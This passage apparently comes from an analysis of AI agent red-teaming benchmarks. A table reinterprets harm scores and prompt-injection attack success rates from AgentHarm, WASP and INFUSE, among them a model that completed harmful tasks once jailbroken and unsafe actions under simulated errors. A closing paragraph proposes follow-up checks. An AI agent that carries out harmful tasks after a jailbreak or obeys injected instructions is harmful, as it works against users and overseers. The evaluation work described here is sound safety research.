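| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score of 13.5% in AgentHarm | Refusal, not format | It refused 85.2% of requests and did well on harmful tasks once a jailbreak worked |
| WASP's attack success rates of 16–86% | Undetermined | The range doesn't say whether the attacks finished |
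| Claude Sonnet 4.6's ASR of 3.2% in INFUSE | Not evidence of safety | A cost cap cut runs short |
| The 22.4% of attacks that worked again with structured tools | Undetermined | There was no replay in the original harness |
| Unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of runs with simulated errors | Not format | The calls were usable, and the faults were in the environment |

Settling some of the undetermined results would take little work. Claude 2 produced about 424 invalid outputs under the basic attack, and one person could sort them in a day or two into refusals, failed attempts at harmful calls, and repeats of the user's request. The INFUSE replays still need a control, which is a second run of the same 456 cases in the original harness.
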